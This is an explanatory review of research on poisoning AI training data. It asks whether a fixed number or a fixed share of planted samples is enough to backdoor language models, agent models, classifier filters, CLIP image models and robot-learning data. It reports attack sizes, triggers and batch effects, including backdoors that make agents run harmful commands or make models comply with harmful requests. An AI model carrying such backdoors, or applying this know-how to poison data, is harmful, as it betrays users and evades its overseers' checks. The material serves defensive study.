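# How few poisoned samples suffice to shift models trained on large real-world datasets

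## What is data poisoning, and why ask whether count or share decides?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters some training examples so that the finished model behaves, in some respect, as the attacker intends. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

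Work on the pre-training of language models used to assume that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, where they found that 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes. If a fixed number is enough, a developer gains no protection by collecting more data. That would matter for chatbots, and it might matter more for cars and robots, which learn from recordings of the physical world.

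### How a planted example changes a model

Modern AI systems mostly learn their behaviour from examples that developers collect, rather than following hand-written rules. An example usually pairs an input with the desired output, such as a photograph with its label, the opening of a text with its next word, or a camera image with the movement a human operator made at that moment. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs the model on an example, compares its output with the recorded one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

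The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which general-purpose AI is trained. In pre-training, the model sees billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose such as answering questions politely or reading X-rays. Many developers keep fine-tuning after release to fix problems that turn up in use. Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages.

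The model trains on a poisoned sample as it does on any other example. When its output differs from the answer the attacker recorded, the weights shift towards that answer. Each shift is tiny, and clean data (all the examples the attacker did not touch) may push the weights back. Much depends on whether the clean data contradict the poison. A thousand correctly labelled photographs of stop signs contradict a mislabelled one, but if the poison teaches the model how to respond to a nonsense word that appears in no clean document, nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

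Poisoned samples are hard to catch before training because nobody can check billions of examples by hand, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers have accepted this because neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their data, but the networks tolerate deliberate error much less well.

### Four things an attacker may want

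One possible aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, from 2017, in which the attacker added stickers to pictures of stop signs in the training data and the classifier learned to misread signs that carried the sticker. It still read ordinary signs normally, which is why an ordinary test can miss a backdoor. Researchers therefore report two figures. The attack success rate is the fraction of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears (for a backdoor, test cases that contain the trigger). Clean performance is how well the model does on everything else.

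An attacker may instead want a wrong answer on one chosen input, without using a trigger. For example, a malware scanner could work normally except that it passes one specific program. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that these attacks barely change overall accuracy, which makes them harder to notice. It also warns that an average success rate hides how much harder some inputs are to flip than others. The number of poisoned samples that was enough for one target may therefore be too small for another.

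An attacker may also want to shift a belief or concept so that the model leans a certain way across a whole subject. Fendley and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which adding 100 to 500 politically slanted answers to a language model's fine-tuning data moved its political leaning. The slant also appeared on questions beyond the planted ones.

An attacker may also want to make the model worse at everything. Early attacks on spam filters made them discard so much legitimate mail that they were no longer worth using. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a current project that asks website owners to serve faulty code to the crawlers that gather training data, with the stated purpose of damaging AI systems.

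The answer about quantity need not be the same for all four. A backdoor adds a rule for a case that may never appear in the clean data. General degradation has to overcome the effect of the clean data across all inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues note that its simplest version, mislabelling examples, may require poisoning a large percentage of the training set. Findings about backdoors therefore can't be extended to the other three without testing them.

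### Count, share, local share and exposure

Cars and robots often learn in a loop. A company can record what its fleet encounters, select some of the recordings, train the next version of the model on them and send that version back to the fleet. Most recordings show uneventful situations that the model already handles. The model has few examples of rare situations, such as a flooded road, a child stepping out between parked cars or a glass slipping from a gripper, and a mistake in one of these can injure someone. Developers therefore often give such examples extra weight in training.

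An attacker can exploit any such loop. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in industrial plants, where operators retrain their attack detectors on data from the running machinery because its normal behaviour changes over time. Someone who can corrupt the signals during retraining can train the detector to miss a later attack.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a driving model on 1,000,000 video clips, of which 1,000 show a flooded road. An attacker has altered 50 of the flooded-road clips to show the driver continuing at speed where the real driver braked.

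The *poison count* is the number of distinct poisoned samples, here 50. The *poison share* is 50 out of 1,000,000, or 0.005%. Papers often call this the poisoning rate, which Fendley and colleagues define as poisoned training points divided by all training points. The *local share* divides the same 50 by only the clips that show the same situation, which gives 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. An *exposure* is one presentation of a sample to the model, so the number of exposures depends on how training uses the data. If training runs through every clip once, the poisoned clips produce 50 exposures. If the developer draws each flooded-road clip ten times, the poisoned clips produce 500 exposures without any extra work by the attacker.

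| | Starting case | Ten times the clean data | Flooded-road clips drawn ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 1,000,000 | about 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flooded-road clips | 1,000 | 9,550 | 1,000 |
| Poison count | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Poison share | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| Local share | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Poisoned exposures | 50 | 50 | 500 |

The middle column applies only if flooded roads are as common in the new data as in the old. If we add nine million clips of dry motorway instead, the poison share still falls tenfold, but the local share stays at 5%. With a backdoor, the gap can be even wider. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, every sample that contains it is poisoned, so the local share is 100% however large the dataset becomes. An experiment that appears to show that share does not matter may therefore have held the local share constant.

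Some evidence supports treating local share as a separate quantity. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features, and report that the number of poisoned samples required is proportional to the subpopulation's size. If the same held for flooded roads, adding more flooded-road clips would protect the model, but adding more clips of dry motorway would not.

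### What is at stake in the arithmetic

Suppose an attack needs to poison 0.1% of the training data. The attacker must plant 1,000 samples in a dataset of one million and 10,000 in a dataset of ten million, so a larger dataset makes the attack harder. Now suppose the attack needs 250 samples regardless of the dataset's size. A larger dataset then makes the attack easier, because the dataset of ten million has ten times as many places to plant the samples and they are harder to find. A reviewer who checks 10,000 samples at random would expect to find two or three poisoned ones in the dataset of one million, but would most likely find none in the dataset of ten million.

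The two rules, a fixed count of 250 poisoned samples and a fixed share of 0.1%, agree only when the dataset has 250,000 samples. The share rule requires fewer poisoned samples in smaller datasets, and the count rule requires fewer in larger ones. An experiment on a single dataset therefore cannot distinguish the rules. For example, a successful attack with 250 poisoned samples in 250,000 fits both. Distinguishing them requires a study that varies the amount of clean data while holding the amount of poison fixed, or the reverse.

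For language models, the number of documents an attacker needs now depends heavily on whether count or share decides. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch learned from 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models read, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. To poison 0.1% of that training data, a share that earlier work had assumed, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of that length. For the smallest model, at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the attacker would need about 7,000. A fixed count of 250 documents is far smaller than either figure. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, calls producing 250 documents trivial compared with producing millions.

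How much this helps a real attacker depends on what each sample costs, which can be very little on the open web. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. One of these held about 400 million images, so $60 would have bought roughly 40,000 of them. At that price, an attacker could afford the samples even if the attack required a percentage of the dataset rather than a fixed number. Anthropic also says that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into the training set at all, more than by the exact number of examples needed. Recordings from cars and robots would cost more if someone has to drive the road or operate the arm for each one, and the difference between a few dozen samples and a few thousand could then decide whether anyone attempts an attack.

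### Documents, frames and episodes

People use "sample" to mean different things, though the discussion so far assumes a shared definition. Even a document has no fixed length. As Anthropic observes, an attacker who could be sure of getting one poisoned web page into the training data could make that page longer.

The problem is much worse in robotics. A robot typically learns from episodes, each a recorded run of a task such as putting a mug on a plate. Each episode contains many frames, and models usually train on single frames or short stretches of them. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used 22,900 episodes containing 10.6 million frames, or about 463 frames per episode. In *CLAMP* (2026), 553,592 simulated episodes became about 358.5 million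 training examples, or about 648 per episode. No fixed ratio converts demonstrations to training samples, because the number of samples in a demonstration depends on its length and on how the developer prepares the data, as *VLA Foundry* (2026) notes.

The episode is not a fixed unit either. *LA4VLA* (2026) cut 9,560 robot episodes, averaging 288 frames, into short single-action pieces and kept 33,116 of them, averaging 46 frames. It calls these pieces episodes too. A count of poisoned episodes is therefore less precise than a count of poisoned images, since three episodes could mean about 140 frames or nearly 2,000 training examples, depending on the dataset.

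Repetition during training widens the gap. Shukor and colleagues ran 200,000 training steps with 256 samples in each, so training used each frame nearly five times on average. At that rate, three poisoned episodes would produce about 6,700 exposures. Neighbouring frames in a recording look almost alike, so the model learns less from the second than from the first, and the exposures should not be counted as 6,700 separate lessons. How much less it learns has to be measured by experiment and can't be determined from a raw frame count.

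Whether a fixed count or a fixed share is harder for an attacker to reach can depend on the unit. For SmolVLA's 22,900 episodes, a share of 0.1% is 23 episodes. A fixed count of 250 episodes is harder to reach because robot datasets are still small, and 250 is more than 1% of this one. If the unit is frames, 250 is only about half of one episode, and the fixed count is the easier requirement. "A few hundred poisoned samples" can therefore mean either a serious collection effort or a few seconds of recording, and a figure from language models is not enough to tell which.

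## What happened when language-model studies varied count and share separately?

Souly and colleagues tested whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They held the number fixed while increasing the clean data, and in further tests they changed the share directly. Other groups have since measured how many poisoned samples are needed for other behaviours, and some of their figures are far from 250.

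### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size at the standard ratio of tokens to weights, which meant about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

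The backdoor was crude, in that the model had to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pre-training. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has been trained to refuse them.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next into a single score. The perplexity is 10 if each of those tokens had a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 if each had a probability of one in a thousand. Fluent text therefore scores much lower than a string of random tokens. For 300 test prompts, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. They counted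 an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had noticeably degraded.

At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

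The attack can't have required a fixed share of poisoned documents. The smallest model needed more than 100 of them. At the same share, the largest model, which trained on nearly 22 times as much data, would have needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough.

The experiment tests the count rule less precisely, because it used only three counts. For each model size, the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the final results. The training curves make a large change unlikely. Because the poison was spread evenly through the data, a model 40% of the way through training had been trained on about 40% of the poisoned documents, regardless of its size, and the backdoor took hold at a similar stage in all of the models. The match was closest with 500 documents, where the ranges across seeds overlapped for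 every model.

The comparison across model sizes is also confounded, because larger models got more clean data but also tend to learn more from each example. The extra data may have diluted the poison somewhat, and the extra model size may have cancelled that effect. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the runs with half and double the data test it. In those runs, a fourfold range of clean data made little difference at a fixed model size. The cleanest comparison therefore covers a factor of four, while the better-known factor of 20 involves changes in both model size and data. The distinction matters to a developer who keeps adding data to a model of the same size, but not to one who scales both together.

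### Changing the share directly

Training from scratch is expensive, so for the next tests Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published intermediate versions from throughout its training. They also changed the backdoor so that the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, a more targeted change than producing gibberish.

The researchers took the model from halfway through its original training and trained it for 300 more steps, each a single update of the weights using a batch of 1,024 passages. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. All the runs used the same total amount of data, so a higher share also meant more poisoned passages. To separate the effects of count and share, the researchers compared the runs at points where they had trained on equal numbers of poisoned passages. The success rates were nearly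 the same across the fifty-fold range of shares, even though the low-share runs had trained on far more clean text by those points.

The number of poisoned passages needed did depend somewhat on how densely they were packed into batches. The researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poisoned passages and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Denser batches required more poisoned passages in total, but spacing out batches of the same density did not change the number needed. The researchers suspect that poisoning a model takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so denser batches use more samples to reach that number.

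Concentrating the poison can greatly increase the number of samples needed. In another test, which used batches made up entirely of poison, the backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 passages, to become strong. Real attackers are unlikely to achieve such a concentration in a web-scale dataset. Still, 4,100 and 250 come from the same paper, which is a good reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold. "Near-constant" means that the number changes little as the clean data grows and the rest of the set-up stays the same.

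The researchers used the all-poison test to find out whether a model already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training and gave all three the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four poisoned batches, even though the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

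Clean text that came after the poison had more effect. Once the backdoors worked almost every time, the researchers trained on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps, and the success rates slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, although all the backdoors had started out about equally strong. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which one makes a backdoor last longest.

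### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough that a developer could realistically make one a hundred times larger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and used each example once. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data had a minimal effect. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

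The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The pattern held, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models, so the researchers could not establish why.

The German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo gives the clearest numbers. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings at the largest size had only one run because of the cost, so the threshold there is less precise than at the smaller sizes.

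The learning rate, which the developer chooses, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the dataset of 1,000, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Dataset size alone therefore can't show how many poisoned samples a system can tolerate, because that also depends on how the system is trained.

Souly and colleagues also searched for formulas that fit these results. For Llama they arrived at

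success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the poison count. With no poison, 0.86^β equals 1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, which is close to zero. Each further poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.86. As the exponent approaches zero, n raised to that power approaches 1, however large n is, and the size of the dataset stops mattering.

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. For fine-tuning, at least, "near-constant" means that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. The formula for Pythia has no term for dataset size.

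These formulas describe the trend better than they predict the count. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 and 37 poisoned examples for the same two dataset sizes, well below the observed 50 to 90. The researchers also warn that many other functions would fit the data about as well.

All of this applies to poison shuffled in with the clean data. When the researchers put the poison in one block, the amount of clean data mattered. With all the poison at the end of fine-tuning, 100 examples worked and 20 did not, and the model needed fewer poisoned examples if it had first trained on 1,000 harmless ones rather than 10,000. With all the poison at the beginning, later training on clean examples weakened the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 of them. Developers might see these effects if they retrain on each new instalment of recordings instead of shuffling all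 the data together.

### Which clean data grew

The Llama experiment increased only one kind of clean data, ordinary harmless instructions. Each dataset also contained poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger that the model learned to answer, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger that it learned to refuse. With 100 poisoned examples, the smallest and largest datasets compare as follows.

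| | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with the trigger (poisoned) | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests without it (refused) | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless instructions | 800 | 99,800 |
| Poison share | 10% | 0.1% |
| Local share among harmful requests | 50% | 50% |
| Local share among examples with the trigger | 100% | 100% |

The poison share fell a hundredfold while both local shares stayed the same. The added data was mostly harmless instructions that had little to do with how the model should treat a harmful request. The result shows that unrelated data does not weaken the poison. Because refusals and poison always rose together, the experiment can't separate their effects or show what would happen if a developer added 10,000 more refusals and the attacker added nothing.

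The German test on GPT-3.5-turbo is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Its clean examples were questions answered in English, and its poisoned examples were similar questions answered in German. Adding clean data therefore gave the model more examples of correct behaviour on similar inputs, yet the attack still needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples. However, the clean questions never contained the trigger, so none of them showed the model a triggered question answered in English.

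The same was true in pre-training. The local share among examples with the trigger therefore stayed at 100% in all these experiments, so a rule based on that share would have predicted the same results as a rule based on count. Testing which rule holds would require adding more and more clean examples that pair the trigger with the correct behaviour, while holding the poison fixed.

In the flooded-road example, Souly and colleagues in effect added clips of dry motorway rather than clips of drivers braking in floods. Vassilev and colleagues report a proportional rule for subpopulations, which gives some reason to expect that adding the braking clips would produce a different result.

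The pre-training evidence also covers only a roughly 20-fold increase in clean data, up to 260 billion tokens and 13 billion weights. Anthropic restricts the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. None of the 72 models received the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that stage, fine-tuning on correct answers removed most of the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complicated behaviours would take more data to plant, and later work suggests that they often do.

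### Replications in fine-tuning

Within weeks, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) replicated the result in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The trigger was meant to make the models agree to harmful requests. The attack's success rate rose sharply and levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size.

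However, a model that agrees does not necessarily go on to produce harmful content. The Llama models often did, while GPT-3.5-turbo tended to agree and then stop. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs to "work" therefore depends on whether a researcher records agreement or harmful content. Tan and colleagues also matched every poisoned example with one refusal, so their replication has the same main limitation as the Llama experiment.

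The result also extends to the filters that developers place around chatbots. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in such a filter regardless of the size of its training set.

The number of poisoned examples needed was much higher for AI agents, which act by issuing commands to other software. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up about 49% of the data. Success did not rise or fall steadily with the poisoned share.

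### Fifteen to 25 examples for a small adapter

At the other extreme, a narrow task can require very few poisoned samples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train on top of an existing model and share as separate files. The adapter was meant to flag text designed to hijack a chatbot, and the backdoor made it fail to flag such text. Lelle trained it on top of a base model with 1.5 billion weights, using 546 clean examples and a varying number of poisoned ones.

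Up to 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on average with 15 examples, 56% with 19, and 92% with 23. With 18 to 22 examples, the results varied widely between runs. Each run used its own poisoned examples and starting weights, so two attackers who each used 20 examples could have got quite different results. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95% throughout.

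Lelle then changed other parts of the set-up. On a related model with 7 billion weights, 5 poisoned examples gave 58% success and 15 were enough for a reliable attack. Halving the adapter's rank, which controls how much it can change the base model, cut the success rate with 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 53%. Changing the trigger instead cut it to 79%. The task and the clean data were the same in all of these runs, so the number of poisoned examples needed can vary even within one task.

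Lelle never varied the amount of clean data, so the results fit a rule of about 4% poisoned data as well as a rule of about 23 poisoned samples.

The results may also depend on how often a model is trained on each poisoned example. Each run made 200 updates with 16 examples per update, or 3,200 presentations, so the adapter was trained on every example five or six times. Twenty-three poisoned examples therefore gave around 130 exposures. If someone added clean data but kept the number of updates at 200, the adapter would be trained on each poisoned example less often, and the attack might weaken even with the same count. In the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, by contrast, the model was trained on each poisoned example exactly once, regardless of dataset size.

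### When the clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case in which poisoning largely failed without clean data. It measured how often a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered in German after a trigger. When trained only on poisoned examples, the model never did so with 5,000 examples and did so at most 4% of the time with 100,000. When the training data also included 100,000 clean examples, about 500 poisoned ones were enough to teach the behavior. In a single run on another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones brought the rate to 92%.

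Neither simple rule explains this. Adding clean data should make no difference if only the number of poisoned samples matters, and it should make the attack harder if only their share matters.

The figure of 500 also held only for batches of 128 examples. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the attack failed completely, although those runs made more updates. This is in tension with Souly and colleagues' finding that packing poison densely into batches made it less efficient. If the attack here depends on how many poisoned examples land in the same batch, then share still matters indirectly, because adding clean data at a fixed batch size leaves fewer poisoned examples in each batch.

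### A behaviour for which 250 documents failed

The clearest case in which 250 poisoned documents were not enough comes from pre-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text, then trained them further on clean data to make them agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a harmful command after a trigger. The agents never did this in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three model sizes.

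The measure was generous to the attacker, too. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the command. For a trigger that does not occur in ordinary text, they obtained these rates at the end of training:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
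|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Neither rule explains why the middle model is by far the most vulnerable in the bottom row, where the count is the same in all three cells and the share falls from left to right. Each cell is a single run, and when Hu and colleagues repeated a stronger attack on the largest model with three seeds, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The table is good evidence that 250 documents were too few for this behaviour, but we can infer little from it about how the number needed changes with dataset size.

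Comparing the experiments by number of documents also makes the earlier result look somewhat stronger than it is. The poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. The results still differ when compared by tokens. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and none of those runs exceeded 1.4%.

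The attack did work with far more poison. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents of that length, the largest model ran the harmful command on 93% of test prompts if the trigger was ordinary text. It did so on 3% when the same amount of poison was written differently. A poison count therefore means little without a description of what the poisoned samples contain.

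In those runs, all three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so count and share were both fixed. Success still rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%. If larger models are that much easier to poison, the growth in model size in the 72-model experiment could have hidden some of the dilution from its growing datasets. The behaviour tested here is very different from gibberish, though, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

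Hu and colleagues could only measure the backdoor properly once the model had become an agent, so it is hard to say how much of the extra poison was needed to teach a harder behaviour and how much to survive the clean training that followed. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on the task. It was about 23 examples for Lelle's small classifier, 50 to 90 for a change of language in GPT-3.5-turbo, and somewhere above 2,500 documents for an agent that runs harmful commands with any regularity. The best-supported finding is that adding unrelated clean data does little to raise the number for a simple backdoor, but the number has to be measured again for each new behaviour, model and training method.

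## How few poisoned images have shifted models trained on web data?

Four years before the 250-document result, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) planted a backdoor using about 300 poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Changing how a model classified one chosen picture took even fewer poisoned images. Later work on image generators tested the effect of adding more clean data that contradict the poison, which the language-model experiments did not do.

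### How a model learns from captions

Carlini and Terzis attacked models built like CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training takes a batch of pairs (1,024 in these experiments) and measures how similar each image's embedding is to each caption's. It then adjusts both networks so that an image scores high with its own caption and low with the other 1,023. This is called contrastive training. For image j, it reduces the error

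−log( exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk/τ) )

where s_jk is the similarity between image j and caption k, the sum runs over every caption in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. As the image's own caption pulls ahead of the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the error approaches zero. Training applies the same formula from captions to images.

The images need no labels. To classify a photograph, the trained model compares the photograph's embedding with the embeddings of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. A poisoned sample is usually an image whose caption describes something else. Training on it pulls the image's embedding towards captions about the wrong subject.

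### Three images in 3 million

Carlini and Terzis used two web datasets, Conceptual Captions with 3 million pairs and a subset of YFCC with 15 million. They chose a target image at random and one of 1,000 object classes as the wrong answer, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned samples. With three poisoned samples in Conceptual Captions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess.

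The backdoor was meant to make the model give a chosen label to any image with a small patch added to it. With about 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, it succeeded 50% of the time. Comparable attacks on models trained with hand-labelled images had needed to poison about 1% of the data. The backdoor probably took more samples than the single-image attack because the model had to learn a rule that works on every picture instead of memorising one picture.

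Training went through the data 30 times, so three poisoned samples produced 90 exposures and 300 produced 9,000. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used each poisoned example only once.

### The same poison in smaller datasets

The main backdoor experiment took about 10,000 hours on graphics processors, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis used a measure that needed less computing: how much the patch raised the similarity between two images' embeddings. In their models, two random images typically had a similarity of about 0.1. Once a model had the backdoor, adding the patch to both images raised this to 0.78, about five standard deviations above normal. Images with similar embeddings usually get the same label, so this measure is a reasonable substitute for the attack's success rate.

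They then trained models on 50,000 to 3 million pairs, keeping the number of poisoned images at 75 or 300. The results and poison shares were as follows.

| Training pairs | 75 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | strong (0.15%) | strong (0.6%) |
| 1 million | strong (0.0075%) | strong (0.03%) |
| 2 million | weaker (0.00375%) | strong (0.015%) |
| 3 million | weaker (0.0025%) | strong (0.01%) |

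Carlini and Terzis concluded that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack, provided that it contains enough poisoned samples. The right-hand column supports them, but every result in the table would also fit if the backdoor became strong whenever poisoned samples exceeded 0.005% of the dataset. The number of poisoned images alone can't explain why 75 were enough for 1 million pairs and too few for 2 million. To rule out the percentage threshold, the researchers would have had to use much less poison in the small datasets. At 0.005%, two or three poisoned images should be enough for 50,000 pairs, and they did not test that.

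Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two rules better in *ToxicTextCLIP*. They attacked CLIP models through captions rather than images, and kept the share of poisoned samples fixed as the dataset grew, so their number grew too. If only the share mattered, the success rate would have stayed constant. Instead, it rose quickly with the number of poisoned samples and then levelled off. Larger datasets also gave the model more training, which may explain part of the rise. Still, the result suggests that an attack needs some minimum number of samples even when their share is high, and the runs with 75 images suggest that this minimum rises somewhat as the dataset grows.

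Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the model and never managed to backdoor one with 1 million weights. With 5 million weights the backdoor was sometimes strong and sometimes almost absent, and with 30 million it was strong every time. Their dataset runs all used a model of about 29 million weights, which may be why dilution showed up there. In Souly and colleagues' 72 models, growth in model size may have made up for dilution.

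### Fifteen images in 15 million

On the larger YFCC dataset, 15 poisoned samples changed the classification of a chosen image 20% of the time. This was half the success rate of three poisoned samples in 3 million, even though the share of poisoned samples was the same. The rate would have been equal if success depended only on that share, and at least as high if it depended only on the number of poisoned samples.

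Chance may explain some of the gap. Carlini and Terzis calculated success rates from 32 models, and if they did so for both datasets, the rates correspond to about 13 and 6 successes. The datasets also differ in more than size. When Yao and colleagues trained on 1 million pairs from each, backdoors still needed more poisoned samples on YFCC. For searches containing the trigger to return the attacker's kind of image near the top of the results more than 80% of the time, they needed 50 to 75 poisoned samples on Conceptual Captions and 75 to 250 on YFCC. They suspect that YFCC's noisier captions make any false association harder to learn.

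Noise is a weaker explanation for attacks on a single image, though. Yao and colleagues found that the success of these attacks levelled off at 35 poisoned captions per image on both datasets, with 23 of 24 succeeding on Conceptual Captions and 22 of 24 on YFCC. The drop from 40% to 20% may therefore reflect some real dilution by the larger dataset.

The largest test of this kind used LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025%, and changed the classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They could alter only the images, not the captions, which makes the attack harder. They did not report results for smaller counts, so 1,000 is an upper limit on what these attacks needed.

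### Different triggers, and a backdoor nobody planted

Later experiments have also succeeded in backdooring CLIP models, but the number of poisoned images has varied widely. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports a success rate of 93% with 250 poisoned images in a model trained from scratch. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated Carlini and Terzis's backdoor on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that were still online. About 230 poisoned images gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% in the original study with the same share of images poisoned. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain the difference.

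Huang and colleagues also tried other triggers and a second type of image network. With the second network and about 2,300 poisoned images, the attack's success rate ranged from 12% to nearly 100% depending on the trigger. All of these runs used the same clean data and the same number of poisoned images, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned images can explain the range.

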